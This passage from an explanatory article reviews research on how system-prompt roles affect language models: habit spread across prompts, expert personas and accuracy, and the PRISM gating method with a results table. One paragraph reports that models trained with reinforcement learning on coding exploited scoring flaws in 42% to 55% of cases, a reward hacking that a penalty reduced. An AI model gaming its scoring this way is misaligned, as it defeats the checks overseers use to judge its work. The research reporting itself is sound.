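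The role prompt used in training also affects how far a trained habit spreads to other prompts. Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models, one for each combination of 15 system prompts, four habits (such as mentioning goblins) and two base models. They measured how closely each habit was tied to its training prompt by subtracting its average rate under the other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. Habits were more closely tied to the training prompt when that prompt produced activations unlike the default assistant's, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3 4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Making one playful prompt behave more like the default before training caused habits trained afterwards to spread further, which suggests that closeness to the default is part of the cause.

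This may explain the goblins at OpenAI. The Nerdy prompt asked for a playful "AI mentor", which is close to an ordinary assistant, so a habit learned there would probably also appear without the prompt. Marta is much less like an assistant, so her clipped sentences should be easier to confine to her own prompt than a friendly tutor's habits.

Zhao and colleagues also limited the spread by adding a training penalty for changes in the model's behaviour under a reference persona, measured by KL divergence. In reinforcement learning on coding tasks, models had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring in 42% to 55% of cases. The penalty reduced this to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, and the models kept their gains in accuracy.

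### Expert roles and accuracy

Developers also assign roles hoping for better answers, for example by telling the model that it is a doctor. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles on 2,410 exam questions from MMLU, with open models from four families. None of the roles significantly improved accuracy over a prompt without a role, and some reduced it. Telling the model whom it was talking to worked slightly better than assigning it a role.

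Picking the best role for each question after seeing the results would have raised accuracy a good deal, but automatic methods for choosing a role in advance often did no better than chance. The first result is weaker than it sounds, because if 162 roles are tried on a multiple-choice question, at least one will usually produce the right answer even if roles affect the model at random.

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026), the effect of a role depends on the task. The researchers wrote descriptions of experts in subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, and of a few general roles such as a safety monitor. For Qwen 2.5 7B, an expert role raised the score on science questions by 0.60 on a ten-point scale and lowered the coding score by 0.65. The safety monitor role increased refusals of prompts designed to get round safety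 training from 53% to 71%. On MMLU, even the shortest role lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and the longest lowered it to 66.3%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts, but they didn't test this.

PRISM is a proposal to apply the role only where it helps. The model first writes questions suited to each expert and answers each one with and without the expert's description. It then compares the two answers in both orders. If it picks the answer written with the description both times, that answer goes into the training data for a LoRA adapter, without the description. This is context distillation, limited to the cases where the description seemed to help.

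A small gate decides when to use the adapter. It reads $h(x)$, the model's activation for the question $x$ after the first layer, and computes

$$R(x)=\sigma\big(W\cdot h(x)\big)$$

where $W$ is a set of trained weights. If $R(x)$ is at least 0.5, the software switches the adapter on. Otherwise the original model answers. The table compares this with giving the model a matching expert prompt every time. The first test for each model covers eight kinds of written task, scored out of 10, and the safety test gives the share of harmful requests refused.

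| Model and test | No added role | Expert prompt | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, written tasks | 7.56 | 7.53 | 7.76 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 71.7% | 69.0% | 71.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, safety | 60.3% | 67.3% | 63.7% |
| Mistral 7B, written tasks | 8.74 | 7.16 | 8.99 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 59.8% | 58.4% | 59.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety | 85.5% | 87.4% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, written tasks | 7.23 | 7.46 | 7.76 |
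| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 68.4% | 46.3% | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety | 52.9% | 62.0% | 52.9% |

Expert prompts helped with safety and hurt MMLU on all three models. Any gain in writing is much less certain. On writing tasks, the expert prompt raised Qwen's score from 7.20 to 7.30 and lowered the other two models' scores, but all three changes were within the margin of error. Llama's very large loss on MMLU also looks suspicious, because its accuracy on social science fell to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The model may often have answered in a form the scoring didn't recognise.

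PRISM avoided the losses on MMLU mainly by leaving the adapter off. For Qwen, the gate switched the adapter on for about 6% of MMLU questions, compared with 73% to 78% of the safety prompts. But PRISM kept only part of the safety gain on Qwen and none of it on Llama. On two models trained for long reasoning, the gate sent over 97% of questions to the original model, so PRISM changed little.

All of these models have 7 or 8 billion weights. Playing a character may lower scores less in larger models, since *Persistent Personas?* found that the gap between a model's scores with and without a character shrank as model size increased. Some gap remained even for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

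A developer couldn't use PRISM's gate for Marta without changing which answers it learns to select. The gate switches the role off when the ordinary model would give a better answer, but Marta mustn't give the ordinary model's answer to a question about the *Titanic*.
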